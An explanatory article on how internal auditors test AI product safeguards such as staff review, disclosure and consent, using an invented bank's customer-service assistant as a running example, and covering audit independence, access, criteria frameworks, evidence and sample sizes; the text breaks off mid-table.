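# Internal audits of AI products: testing whether disclosure, consent, accountability, escalation and design review work in practice

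## What an internal audit of an AI product is

In an internal audit of an AI product, people who work for an organisation but do not run the product check whether its safeguards exist and whether they work when customers use it. These checks are needed because what staff and software do can come to differ from what the organisation has written down. For example, an invented bank has a customer-service assistant (the example assistant) that handles 100,000 conversations a month and can refuse some requests, such as fee refunds. Under the bank's policy, a member of staff reviews every refusal before the customer receives it. An auditor opens the log of refusals and finds no reviewers' names, because nobody has reviewed any of them. The managers who wrote the policy may believe that the reviews take place, and so may customers who have read about them on the bank's website.

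*Internal audit* is a function inside an organisation that checks its governance and safeguards independently of the people who run them, and reports to the board. At the bank, it is the department that opened the log. A *control* is a rule, step or mechanism meant to prevent, detect or correct a particular failure. Here the control is the review, which should catch customers whom the assistant wrongly turned away. A *criterion* is the stated requirement against which the auditor judges what they find, such as "A member of staff reviews every refusal before the customer receives it". A statement like "We take fairness seriously" can't serve as a criterion, because no log entry could contradict it.

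Whether a control works depends on both its design and its operation. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would meet its purpose if people carried it out as written. If the bank's reviewers could see the assistant's refusal but not the customer's account, they could review every case on time and still be unable to spot a wrong refusal. *Operating effectiveness* is whether people or software carried out the control consistently, and with the intended result, over a period. The empty log is a failure of operation. A badly designed review needs a new design, while a review that nobody performs may only need staff, time and a manager who checks. Auditors generally look at design first, because there is little point in counting how often people performed a step that could never have worked.

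### The three lines

Internal auditors use the three lines model to describe their place in an organisation. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, reissued the model on July 8, 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*, and Mims (2026) summarises the roles in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The first line is managers and operating staff, who own the risks and run the controls from day to day. At the bank, that means the product team, the engineers who maintain the assistant and the customer-service staff who should have reviewed the refusals. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements about whether governance and controls work. Internal audit may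 also give advice, but it takes no management decisions, because auditors who had designed the review would later be auditing their own work.

Seen this way, the empty log points to two failures. The customer-service staff did not do the reviews, and the compliance staff, whose job includes monitoring, did not notice. An auditor should report both.

The reporting line to the board matters because the auditor may have to report bad news about senior people. This arrangement is normal, at least in North America. Of the 373 heads of internal audit who answered a survey in late 2025 for the Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, 85% reported functionally to an audit committee, board or similar body. Functional reporting means that this body approves the audit plan and oversees the head of audit's evaluation and pay.

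### Evaluations, certificates and external audits

Several other checks have similar names or overlap with internal audit. In a model evaluation, a tester gives an AI model a set of inputs and measures what it does. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and of scheming and deception by Apollo Research, both outside organisations. An evaluator could send the bank's assistant a thousand refund requests and count the wrong refusals. The bank's auditors might well use that count as evidence, but it would not show whether anyone reviewed the refusals that real customers received, because the evaluation does not cover the reviewers' work.

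Gomez and colleagues sort what an internal auditor could examine into three levels: the model, the systems around it (logging, access controls, monitoring, incident response) and the governance above it (release decisions, escalation, the power to override). They argue for looking beyond the model partly because results about a model go out of date quickly, as developers change it and users find new ways around its safeguards, whereas lines of authority seldom change. They are writing about catastrophic risks at the companies that build the most advanced models, not about smaller matters such as refunded fees, and their ratings of how fast each kind of assurance goes out of date are judgements rather than measurements. The same reasoning still applies to the bank. If its supplier updates the model, last month's evaluation may be worthless, but the auditor still needs to know who reviews the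 refusals.

A certificate is an outside body's statement that an organisation meets a published standard, such as one from ISO, the international standards organisation. A SOC 2 report does a similar job for a service company's customers by giving an accounting firm's opinion on the company's controls over security and related matters. For a type 1 report, the accountants look at the design of the controls on a given date, and for a type 2 report they also test how the controls operated over a period, usually several months. Anyone relying on a SOC 2 report should check its type and whether the AI product was in its scope. Even if it was, certifiers and accountants work from criteria that suit many organisations, so they may never examine the bank's particular promise about refusals.

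External audits differ from internal ones mainly in who does them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts an organisation's own audit team with independent third parties. These are audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and, for some high-risk systems in the European Union, "notified bodies" that member states designate to assess whether a system meets the legal requirements. External auditors who start after release may find a harm that has already spread. Internal auditors can start earlier and usually see more, but Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard them as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. That doubt is reasonable, because even a thorough and correct internal audit can give outsiders nothing to rely on.

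### Trust and trustworthiness

The question "Can customers trust the assistant?" combines whether users feel trust with whether the assistant is trustworthy, meaning that their reliance on it is warranted. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than simply more trust, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. John Lee and Katrina See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that people misuse machines they trust too much and neglect useful ones they trust too little.

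The bank could raise its customers' trust by advertising the human review, even though no review takes place. Customers who believed the advertisement would be worse off, perhaps because they would stop disputing refusals that they thought a person had checked. A high satisfaction score therefore does not show whether the safeguard works.

Trustworthiness is the right target for an audit, but it is too broad to test without specifying what the product is trusted to do, for whom and over what period. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI divided it into seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. These are still too broad to test, so an auditor needs a claim that a single case can satisfy or violate, such as "Between January and June, a member of staff with access to the customer's account reviewed each refusal before it went out." The auditor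 can then list the refusals, draw a sample and count the failures.

An audit that tests specific claims produces results only about those claims. If nobody wrote a claim about a particular way of failing, the auditor has no evidence about it, and passing any number of tests does not establish that the assistant is trustworthy. The audit can still cover users' beliefs if a control is supposed to produce them. For example, an auditor can test whether customers realise that they are talking to a machine by asking them.

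### Five kinds of control

Many of the claims worth testing in a product like the example assistant concern one of five kinds of control. In design-stage review, people with the power to change or stop a product assess its risks before anyone builds or releases it. Disclosure means telling users what they need to know, starting with the fact that they are dealing with a machine. Consent means asking users' permission before doing certain things with their data, and respecting a refusal. Accountability means that a named person answers for what the product does and can check and reverse its decisions. Escalation means passing a case or problem to someone with the authority and means to deal with it.

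This grouping is provisional. It has no separate category for accuracy, security or bias, which need their own tests, and published frameworks divide the subject differently. Under the expert group's seven requirements, disclosure belongs to transparency and consent mostly to privacy, while design-stage review has no heading of its own. Gomez and colleagues put both release decisions and escalation at the governance level. The IIA once used three components (strategy, governance and "the human factor") and seven elements, but its *AI Auditing Framework* now covers governance, management and the internal audit function. COSO, an American alliance of accounting and audit bodies, divides all internal control into five components. The bank's empty log could therefore appear under "human oversight" in one audit report and "governance" in another, so someone comparing two audits will learn more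 from the claims the auditors tested than from the headings.

### A short history

Internal audit took shape as a discipline in the 1930s, and a generation later companies began moving their ledgers onto mainframes. At first, many auditors worked "around the computer", comparing what went in with what came out without examining the processing in between. The alternative was to audit "through the computer" by testing the program's own controls, for instance by feeding it made-up transactions whose correct results the auditor already knew. Specialists in this work founded the EDP Auditors Association, now ISACA, in 1969. In 1973, managers at Equity Funding, an American insurer, were found to have filled its records with tens of thousands of invented policies, which strengthened the case for auditing through the computer.

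The best-known algorithm audits of the 2010s came from journalists and academics outside the companies. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Verma and colleagues cite the analysis as having revealed systemic racial bias, but that conclusion was disputed. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true of the same data because they used different criteria of fairness, so an internal auditor has to settle which criterion to use before testing begins.

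Attention then turned to what companies could do themselves. The IIA had already published a framework for auditing AI in 2017, and in 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. Gomez and colleagues credit Jonas Schuett with being among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover the organisational risks of AI that model evaluations miss. They also point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks and report the results to the board or its equivalent, but they may choose who does the assessing. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that assurance at the leading developers covered company-wide governance.

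### How common AI audits are

Auditing AI and auditing with AI are easy to confuse. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of audit departments had AI in their plans in November 2026, while 90% used AI in their own work. The research firm Gartner (2026) polled 161 heads of audit in May and found that 93% used AI. That figure counts auditors who work with AI, whether or not they examine anyone else's use of it.

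An audit plan may include AI but give it only one small review, so the time auditors spend on it is a better sign of how much attention it gets. For the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, thirteen European institutes of internal auditors surveyed 797 heads of audit and senior auditors in March and April 2026. Of these, 52% put "digital disruption, new technologies and AI" among their organisation's five biggest risks, ranking it second of sixteen. Only 34% put it among the five areas that take up most of their time, and it ranked eighth on that measure. It came last for the maturity of the organisation's risk management, averaging 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, 57% had increased their coverage of it since the previous year's plan, more than for any other risk.

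Worldwide results are similar. In 2025, 48% of respondents ranked digital disruption, including AI, among the top five risks (IIA, *New Report Reveals Geopolitical Uncertainty and Digital Disruption Risks on the Rise*), and 32% ranked it among the five areas that took the most audit time (IIA, *Risk in Focus 2026*). After the next survey round, which drew more than 3,000 responses, the IIA's *Risk in Focus* reports for 2026/2027 concluded that the fastest-changing risks had some of the lowest audit coverage.

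All of these categories combine AI with other technology, so none shows how much effort goes into AI alone. The Internal Audit Foundation asked North American heads of audit to divide the coming year's plan among fourteen areas. They gave 9% to cybersecurity and 8% to other IT, but AI was not a separate area. None of the seven questions in the European survey concerned what the auditors had tested, so a department that read the bank's policy could have given the same answers as one that opened the log.

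## Setting up the audit: independence, access, scope and criteria

Before the audit starts, the bank's board and head of audit have to decide who will do the work, what the auditors may see, what they will examine and how often, and which requirements they will apply. These decisions depend on one another. For example, even a skilled outside firm can't judge whether the assistant refused the right refunds if it may not see customers' accounts.

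### Who does the audit

A company can employ its own auditors, hire a firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues compare these arrangements for companies that build the most advanced AI models. In-house auditors know the organisation, can follow a problem for years and work within its existing security. However, they may lack experience of either auditing or AI, and outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly and has a mature method and experience of other companies. But it knows less about how staff work in practice, needs the company to share sensitive data, and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice or software.

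Under co-sourcing, a head of audit inside the company decides what to examine, and outside specialists do some of the testing. Gomez and colleagues think this strikes the best balance, because the head of audit can bring in expertise while keeping the most sensitive material inside. However, it requires more coordination. Unless the contract specifies who is responsible, each team may leave the other to follow up a *finding* (a reported gap between a criterion and what the auditor observed, with its cause and effect).

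Their preference partly reflects the unusual secrets these developers hold, above all model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The invented bank rents its model from a supplier and holds no weights, so it mainly has to protect customers' account data, which banks already show to outside accountants under contract. Outsourcing is therefore less risky for the bank than for a frontier developer, and a bank whose auditors know little about AI might reasonably start by outsourcing. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

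*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes the fullest case for such a function. At the time, none of the leading developers seemed to have one. Their own staff often tested models for dangerous capabilities and had reasons to play down worrying results. Auditors could look for capabilities that nobody had tested for and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether a company was keeping its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. A pause would be so expensive that the people deciding would have a strong incentive to call the safeguards adequate. Schuett adds that whistleblowers could report to auditors without confidential information leaving the company.

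Schuett accepts that auditors would slow some releases and that few people know both AI and auditing. He argues from reasoning and from experience in other industries, since he had no audit function at a frontier developer to study. To show how much a board's information matters, he cites the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed anything.

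The usual objection to internal audits is that the company is assessing itself. It pays the auditors, and their findings may embarrass executives who can affect the auditors' careers. Schuett agrees that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent.

One argument for internal audit is that it reports to the board. Schuett describes the problem this addresses as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another who knows more and has different interests. Outside directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to rely on that report. At the bank, for example, the product team might report that reviewers had overturned no refusals all year, and the auditors could add that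 this was because nobody had reviewed any.

Cooling-off periods apply to auditors who used to work on the product. Under the IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, auditors are treated as lacking objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who built the bank's review queue could join the audit department, but would have to leave auditing the queue to colleagues for a year.

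Outside specialists can also examine the most contentious parts, but their involvement proves less than it may seem to. Gomez and colleagues cite the AI developer Anthropic, which had METR review its analysis of the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a list of detailed assumptions, rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. Internal auditors' clearest advantage is access. An employee who can open the bank's log will learn more about the reviews than an independent researcher who can only chat with the assistant.

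All these safeguards make auditors more independent of managers, but not of the company. Suppose the assistant's wrong refusals save the bank money and few customers complain. The auditors can tell the board, but the board may decide to do nothing, and customers may never find out. The objection is therefore stronger when a company asks the public to rely on its internal audit than when a board simply wants to know whether the reviews take place. Schuett himself wants external auditors and independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to work alongside internal audit. He expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and that it may require developers to have an audit function, as banking rules require of banks. He found no such requirement in the EU's AI Act.

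### What the auditors may see

Professional standards call for internal auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues sort that material into four types, which they take from work by Aidan Homewood and colleagues on outside reviews of AI companies:

- Structural information describes how an organisation intends to run itself, and includes policies, organisation charts and board minutes.
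- Procedural information describes how staff and systems should carry out those policies, and includes manuals and system documentation.
- Operational information comes from what people do in practice, and includes interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which staff take the auditor through a task.
- Technical information includes logs, settings, test results, code and model weights.

The categories overlap, and Gomez and colleagues list logs under both procedural and technical information. In the bank example, the policy in which the bank promises a review is structural, the reviewers' manual is procedural, a reviewer's account of how they get through a busy afternoon is operational, and the log is technical. An auditor who saw only the policy and the manual could judge the review's design effectiveness, but not its operating effectiveness.

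Gomez and colleagues illustrate the point with Boeing, where audits of the 737 MAX found that staff had not followed documented procedures. They say this contributed to fatal incidents. However, the American regulator's 2024 audit of the production line followed an incident in which a panel blew out of an aircraft in flight but nobody died. The case is better evidence that practice can differ from written procedures than of the harm that results.

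Access also limits how strong a conclusion the auditors can offer. *Reasonable assurance* is a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient evidence, while *limited assurance* is based on less evidence. If the bank's auditors can't open the log, they should offer limited assurance at most and explain what they couldn't examine.

Some restrictions are justified, and auditors can work within them. Under tiered access, each auditor sees only what their task requires. Gomez and colleagues propose a version in which general auditors would read policies and similar records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists would examine weights and security incidents in a clean room, a closed computing environment that has no outside network connection, blocks copying and records everything the user does. A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how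 many queries they can run. OpenAI did both when it let Apollo Research study the hidden reasoning that its o3 and o4-mini models produced before answering.

Auditors can answer some questions without access to the model. For example, METR worked from documents when it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of capability. Such a review can support a conclusion about the test method, but not about the model.

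The bank could use simpler arrangements, such as letting auditors read conversations inside its own systems with account numbers hidden where the test doesn't need them. It matters more that the auditors extract the records themselves, because if the product team chooses which refusals to hand over, it may leave out the bad ones, intentionally or not.

Information from the supplier is harder to get. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) lists suppliers among the main risks because customers can see little of their training data, model updates and controls. The bank's contract should therefore entitle it to notice of model changes and to relevant test results. Auditors should read the contract early, because it may be their only way to get this information.

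### Choosing what to audit

The auditors first need to know which AI products the organisation has. The IIA's *AI Auditing Framework* (2024) suggests starting by asking how the organisation uses AI. Auditors should expect to ask several departments, because many organisations do not manage AI centrally. They then help managers build an inventory, or review an existing one, that records what each tool is for and who uses, manages and oversees it. COSO also recommends regular scans or surveys for "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff have adopted without approval, and adding each tool's data sources, model and change history to the inventory.

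The assistant in this invented example would have its own entry in the inventory. It answers customers' questions and handles simple requests, but should pass some requests to staff. It runs on the supplier's model, follows instructions written by the bank's engineers and can look up the customer's account. The bank says that it tells customers they are talking to a machine, asks permission before using their conversations for other purposes and has staff review refusals. The inventory would list these statements as promises until somebody had tested them.

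Auditors then rank the products by residual risk, which is the likelihood and severity of the harm remaining after existing controls are applied. The assistant would rank well above a tool that summarises staff meetings, because it deals with many customers and can cost them money. A tool that helped to decide mortgage applications might rank higher still, even if it handled far fewer cases.

Risk scores can make this ranking look more exact than it is. In an illustrative register for a frontier developer, Gomez and colleagues give the theft of model weights a score of 15 and the internal misuse of an unreleased model a score of 8. Real scores are also judgements. The scoring is partly circular too, because residual risk depends on whether the controls work, which the auditors don't yet know. In the first year, it makes sense to give untested controls little credit.

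Gomez and colleagues recommend tracing how a harm would come about within a product and marking each point where a control could stop it. At the bank, for example, the assistant might misapply the rules and draft a refusal to a customer who is due a refund. A reviewer should catch the mistake, but if they miss it, the customer can still complain and staff can correct it. The auditors could examine the assistant's accuracy, the review or the handling of complaints. The review deserves particular attention because customers who don't realise that a refusal is wrong will not complain.

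The auditors also have to choose whether to audit at the model, system or governance level, and each level leaves something out. A model-level audit, like a model evaluation, would not show whether staff catch the assistant's errors. Gomez and colleagues rate this level as the most expensive and the most disruptive to releases, because it needs scarce specialists and repeated tests.

A system-level audit would cover the review queue, the logs and the alerts. It could show whether the bank would catch a wrong refusal, but not how many wrong refusals the assistant produces. That number matters because a review that misses one error in ten may be good enough only if the assistant seldom makes mistakes.

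A governance-level audit looks at who may launch, change or stop the assistant. It is cheap because it relies mostly on interviews and documents, but the documents can be in good order while the technology fails. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies. It still left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

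Few audit departments could cover all three levels at once. An illustrative plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days for each of two model-level audits and 80 for an audit of incident response. The bank's auditors could save time by testing the review themselves and using someone else's evaluation of the assistant's accuracy. Schuett points out that the IIA's standards require heads of audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. The bank's auditors should first check that the evaluation covered the current version of the model and requests like those customers make.

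### When to audit

The IIA's standards require auditors to update the risk assessment behind their plan at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing that assessment every quarter. The standards do not specify how often to audit each product. According to Gomez and colleagues, auditors typically audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. An annual audit works better for checking lines of authority than for checking the supplier's model, which could change a month after the auditors finish.

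Auditors can deal with such changes through extra reviews. A rapid review takes about six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance on a narrow question. The bank could decide in advance what would trigger one, such as a new version of the model, a jump in complaints or a new power for the assistant. Otherwise, managers might argue after an event that it was too small to justify an audit.

In continuous auditing, software checks records as they are created. A short program could flag every refusal that lacks a reviewer's name, and it would have exposed the bank's empty log on the first day. However, it could not detect whether a named reviewer had read the case. Gomez and colleagues add that continuous auditing requires investment and specialist skills, and that someone has to audit the auditing software.

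Running the program can also weaken the auditors' independence. If the product team starts to rely on the program to catch missing reviews, it has become one of the bank's controls, and the auditors who run it would be checking their own work. It would be better for the compliance staff to run the program and for the auditors to test whether the staff act on its warnings.

### Choosing the criteria

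Auditors can take criteria from the law, from the organisation's own promises and from published frameworks. The frameworks are particularly useful for noticing subjects the bank has made no promises about. None of the four frameworks discussed here contains a requirement as specific as the bank's promise about refusals.

The *AI Auditing Framework* (The IIA, 2024), last revised in September 2024, is meant specifically for internal auditors. It helps them plan and includes a checklist that the IIA advises them to adapt to their organisation. It does not set the standard a product must meet to pass. The IIA does have mandatory baseline criteria, called Topical Requirements, for assurance work on some other subjects. In March 2026, *IPPF Update* (Seeuws, 2026) listed published and planned requirements on subjects such as cybersecurity, organisational resilience and fraud, but none on AI.

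The IIA has since added four questionnaires, the *AI Framework Support Tools*, which IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described in August as a recent addition. One covers the board's oversight of AI, and two cover how managers handle its risks. Audit committees can use the fourth to assess whether the internal audit plan covers AI properly. Only members can download the questionnaires, so most readers of an audit report based on them could not check the questions. A manager's answer about a control is only a starting point, because the manager may be wrong.

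COSO's guidance on generative AI, published in February 2026, goes into more detail about controls. It applies the five components and 17 principles of COSO's general 2013 framework to eight uses of generative AI, including extracting data, processing transactions and working with people through chat. For each use, it lists risks, controls, evidence and sample measures.

Much of COSO's guidance would suit the bank. COSO recommends that each tool have a named owner with the authority to change it, and that organisations approve and record changes to a model's instructions as they would other important settings. In one of its examples, a legal team used AI to find clauses in contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes, so a test on clean files alone would have missed the problem.

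However, most of COSO's examples concern employees using AI for office work. For chat tools, its sample measures are the share of sessions with citations, the number of blocked prompts, data leaks and completed staff training. None of these would show that a customer was wrongly refused a refund. COSO also leaves each organisation to decide how many errors are acceptable.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness. An auditor could use the list to notice, for instance, that the bank has made no claims about fairness. But NIST wrote the framework for every sector and use, so a company could follow it without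 promising its customers anything specific.

NIST was revising the framework in August 2026, and the White House had told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Auditors who use the framework should therefore record which version they applied. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate, more practical NIST draft, a four-stage method that organisations could use to build their own evaluations, with comments open until October 6.

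ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the only one of the four that outside bodies certify organisations against. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct problems. It must also decide which of the 38 controls listed in an annex apply, and justify leaving out the rest.

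If the bank held this certificate, its customers would have some reason to think it had a method for finding and fixing mistakes, but they would not know whether staff had reviewed the assistant's refusals. The bank would have chosen its own objectives and which parts of the business to submit for certification. The certifier would have checked a sample of records, perhaps without any refusals in it, and the reviews could have stopped the week after the visit. An organisation can also meet the standard while one of its products is failing, if it has a working process for detecting and correcting failures. The bank's auditors could reasonably rely on the certificate to spend less time on general policies, but they would still have to test the review of refusals.

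### One line of the control matrix

A control matrix records these choices in a table with one row for each claim. The row below shows what the auditors might have written about the invented bank's review of refusals before they opened the log. It is laid out vertically for easier reading.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff check the assistant's refusals. |
| Risk | The assistant refuses a refund that is due, and nobody notices. |
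| Control | The system holds each refusal until a reviewer approves or overturns it. |
| Criterion | A member of staff who can see the customer's account reviews every refusal before the customer receives it. |
| Evidence | The assistant's own record of refusals, the review log, and the record of which accounts the reviewers opened. |
| Test | Match the assistant's record to the review log. For a sample of refusals, check who reviewed each one, when, and with what information. Add some refusals known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. |

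The claim, which a customer might read on the bank's website, is too vague to test. The criterion specifies who checks, what they can see and when they do it. The auditors should agree the criterion's wording with the managers before testing starts. Otherwise a manager could respond to a bad result by saying that "check" only meant looking at a few cases a week.

The evidence comes from more than one system because the review log doesn't include refusals that never reached it. The auditors need the *population*, the complete set of cases to which the control should have applied, which here means every refusal in the period. The assistant's own record is the best source for this, although the auditors should check that it is complete too. The deliberately wrong refusals are meant to detect reviewers who open every case on time but approve whatever they see. Before seeing any results, the auditors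 also have to decide how many cases to examine and how many failures to accept.

An empty cell in the matrix can also be a finding. For example, the bank says that it asks permission before using conversations for other purposes. If the auditors can find no control to enter beside that claim, they can record the gap before they start testing.

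## How auditors test whether a control works

Auditors need more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it doesn't. The invented bank's empty log was easy to judge because nobody had reviewed anything. Suppose the bank then hires reviewers, and six months later the log has a name and a time beside every refusal. The auditors now have to check whether each entry reflects a real review and whether any refusals are missing.

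### Forms of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201* ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking about the control, observing it, inspecting records and repeating the control. The standard concerns financial reporting, but the ranking suits AI products just as well.

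Asking staff is the quickest way to test a control. A reviewer can explain how she opens the customer's account and compares the fee with the refund rules. She may also mention problems that no record would show, such as a queue that becomes unmanageable on Mondays. However, she may be describing what she is supposed to do rather than what she does, and under the PCAOB's standard asking is never sufficient by itself. GAO, the US government's audit office, advises in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) that specific answers are usually more reliable than general ones, and that several people's answers are more reliable than one person's. If a reviewer says "I overturned a refusal last Tuesday because we had charged the fee twice" instead of "We're very careful", the auditor can look up the case.

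Observing means watching staff do the work. An auditor who sits beside a reviewer for an afternoon gets good evidence of how the reviewer worked, but as GAO points out, it applies only to that afternoon. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, adds that people may work differently when someone is watching. A reviewer who normally spends ten seconds on a case might spend five minutes when observed.

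Records cover the whole period, and an auditor can inspect them after the event. But a log entry shows only that someone clicked "approve". GAO gives the example of initials on a document, which don't show what the person did before signing. The bank's auditors can learn more from other records or from patterns in the log. If the account system shows that the reviewer never opened the customer's account, or the log shows forty approvals in one minute, the reviews did not take place as the bank describes.

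In reperformance, an auditor repeats the control by taking a refusal, opening the account, applying the refund rules and comparing the answer with the reviewer's. This shows whether the reviewer reached the right result, although a disagreement does not prove the reviewer wrong where the rules leave room for judgement. The auditor needs to know the rules well and should decide before seeing the reviewer's answer.

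Reperformance is a weak test when errors are rare. If 2% of the assistant's refusals are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain about one wrong refusal. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would agree with the auditor about 98% of the time.

To deal with this problem, auditors can place *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known right answers, in the normal flow of work to see whether a control catches them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The deliberately wrong refusals in the bank's control matrix are seeded cases, and a reviewer who approves everything would miss them all.

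The PCAOB's ranking does not include seeded cases, but they are the most direct evidence available for a control meant to catch errors. They are easy to get wrong, though. If the planted errors are more obvious than the assistant's real ones, the test will overstate how well the reviewers catch errors. If the test accounts have names like "Customer 001", reviewers will recognise them and take more care. The auditors also need a reliable way to withdraw each case before it triggers a payment or a message to a customer. Seeded cases do not test whether real refusals reach the queue, so the auditors still have to inspect the records.

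Who produces the evidence also matters. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct assessment, in which auditors test the system themselves, from indirect verification, in which they check tests the audited organisation has run. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification is more efficient, and Lam and colleagues argue that it spares auditors from judging the rigour of their own tests. Their paper is about external auditors, who can build on an internal team's work. Internal auditors often run the tests that external auditors later check, so they have more reason to test directly. If the bank's auditors rely on the product team's tests, they should repeat some of them and find out how the team chose the test cases.

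### The walkthrough

Before testing many cases, auditors usually follow one from beginning to end. In this walkthrough, they question staff, watch them work, inspect records and repeat steps themselves, using the same screens and documents as the staff. At the bank, they might take a refusal from last week and trace it from the customer's message through the assistant's draft, the review queue and the reviewer's decision to the reply.

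At each step, the auditors ask what should happen and what happens when something goes wrong. For example, they ask who reviews the queue when half the team is ill, what happens if the customer closes the chat before the review is complete, and how the system detects that the assistant has refused something. If the system searches for the word "refuse", it may miss "I'm afraid that isn't possible on this account" and send that reply straight to the customer.

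Walkthroughs are mainly useful for finding missing controls and design faults. If the reviewer's screen doesn't show the customer's account, the auditors can report that immediately. GAO's manual does not require them to test the operation of a control whose design is ineffective. But a single case can't show that people carry out a control consistently, so the auditors need a sample to test a review that different people perform many times a day.

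### Is the population complete?

At the bank, the population is every refusal in the six months, including any that never reached the review queue.

If a system fails to recognise 20 out of every 100 refusals and sends them to the customer without review, the review log will contain only the other 80, each with a reviewer's name. An auditor who samples from the log will find no failures, however large the sample, even though the control fails one time in five.

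The same problem occurs in accounting. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, notes that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, they might start from shipping documents, because goods that left the warehouse should have led to a sale.

The bank's auditors likewise need to start with records made before the review log. The assistant's own record of refusals is better than the log, but it will miss the same refusals if it relies on the same software to recognise them. The auditors could search all the conversations for customers who asked for a refund, then use the payment records to remove those who received one. They would read a sample of the rest to see whether the assistant had refused, and look for those refusals in the log. They could also use test accounts to make requests that the assistant ought to refuse, and check that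 each refusal appears in the log.

Simple counts can also help auditors spot missing records. A weekend with no refusals might mean that the logging software had stopped, and a report run with the wrong dates could leave out a month. If the auditors can't establish that the population is complete, their conclusion should cover only "refusals in the log", which is much less useful to the board.

### How many cases to test

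Some tests don't need a sample. The short program that flags refusals without a reviewer's name can cover all six months, and *AS 1105* mentions automation as one reason to test a whole population. Auditors need samples when a person has to read each case, for example to judge whether a review reached the right answer.

Auditors should choose these cases at random from the whole period. Picking out unusually large refunds or cases that led to complaints can also be a good way to find problems. But *AS 1105* does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked cases to the rest of the population, so they should report those results separately.

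Before they start, auditors also have to set the *tolerance*, the highest failure rate at which a control still counts as working. *AS 2315* suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support the sample's results. These figures come from financial auditing, where a missing approval often doesn't damage the accounts. They may be far too high for a control that protects customers. If a control applies to all of the invented bank's 100,000 monthly conversations and fails 5% of the time, it will fail 5,000 times a month.

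The number of cases auditors need to test depends on the failure rate they will tolerate. If a control's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent, randomly chosen cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. For example, if a control fails 10% of the time, 25 cases will all pass about 7% of the time, so 25 clean cases do not rule out a failure rate of 10%.

To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

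(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a clean sample would be even less likely. After a clean sample, the auditor's best estimate of the failure rate is zero, but the bound gives the highest rate that is still plausible. Dividing 3 by the sample size, n, gives almost the same bound and is easier to calculate.

If the auditors accept one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one failure, n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), to the chance of none. With p at 5%, the sum first drops below 5% when n reaches 93.

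| Cases tested | Failures found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | about 11% |
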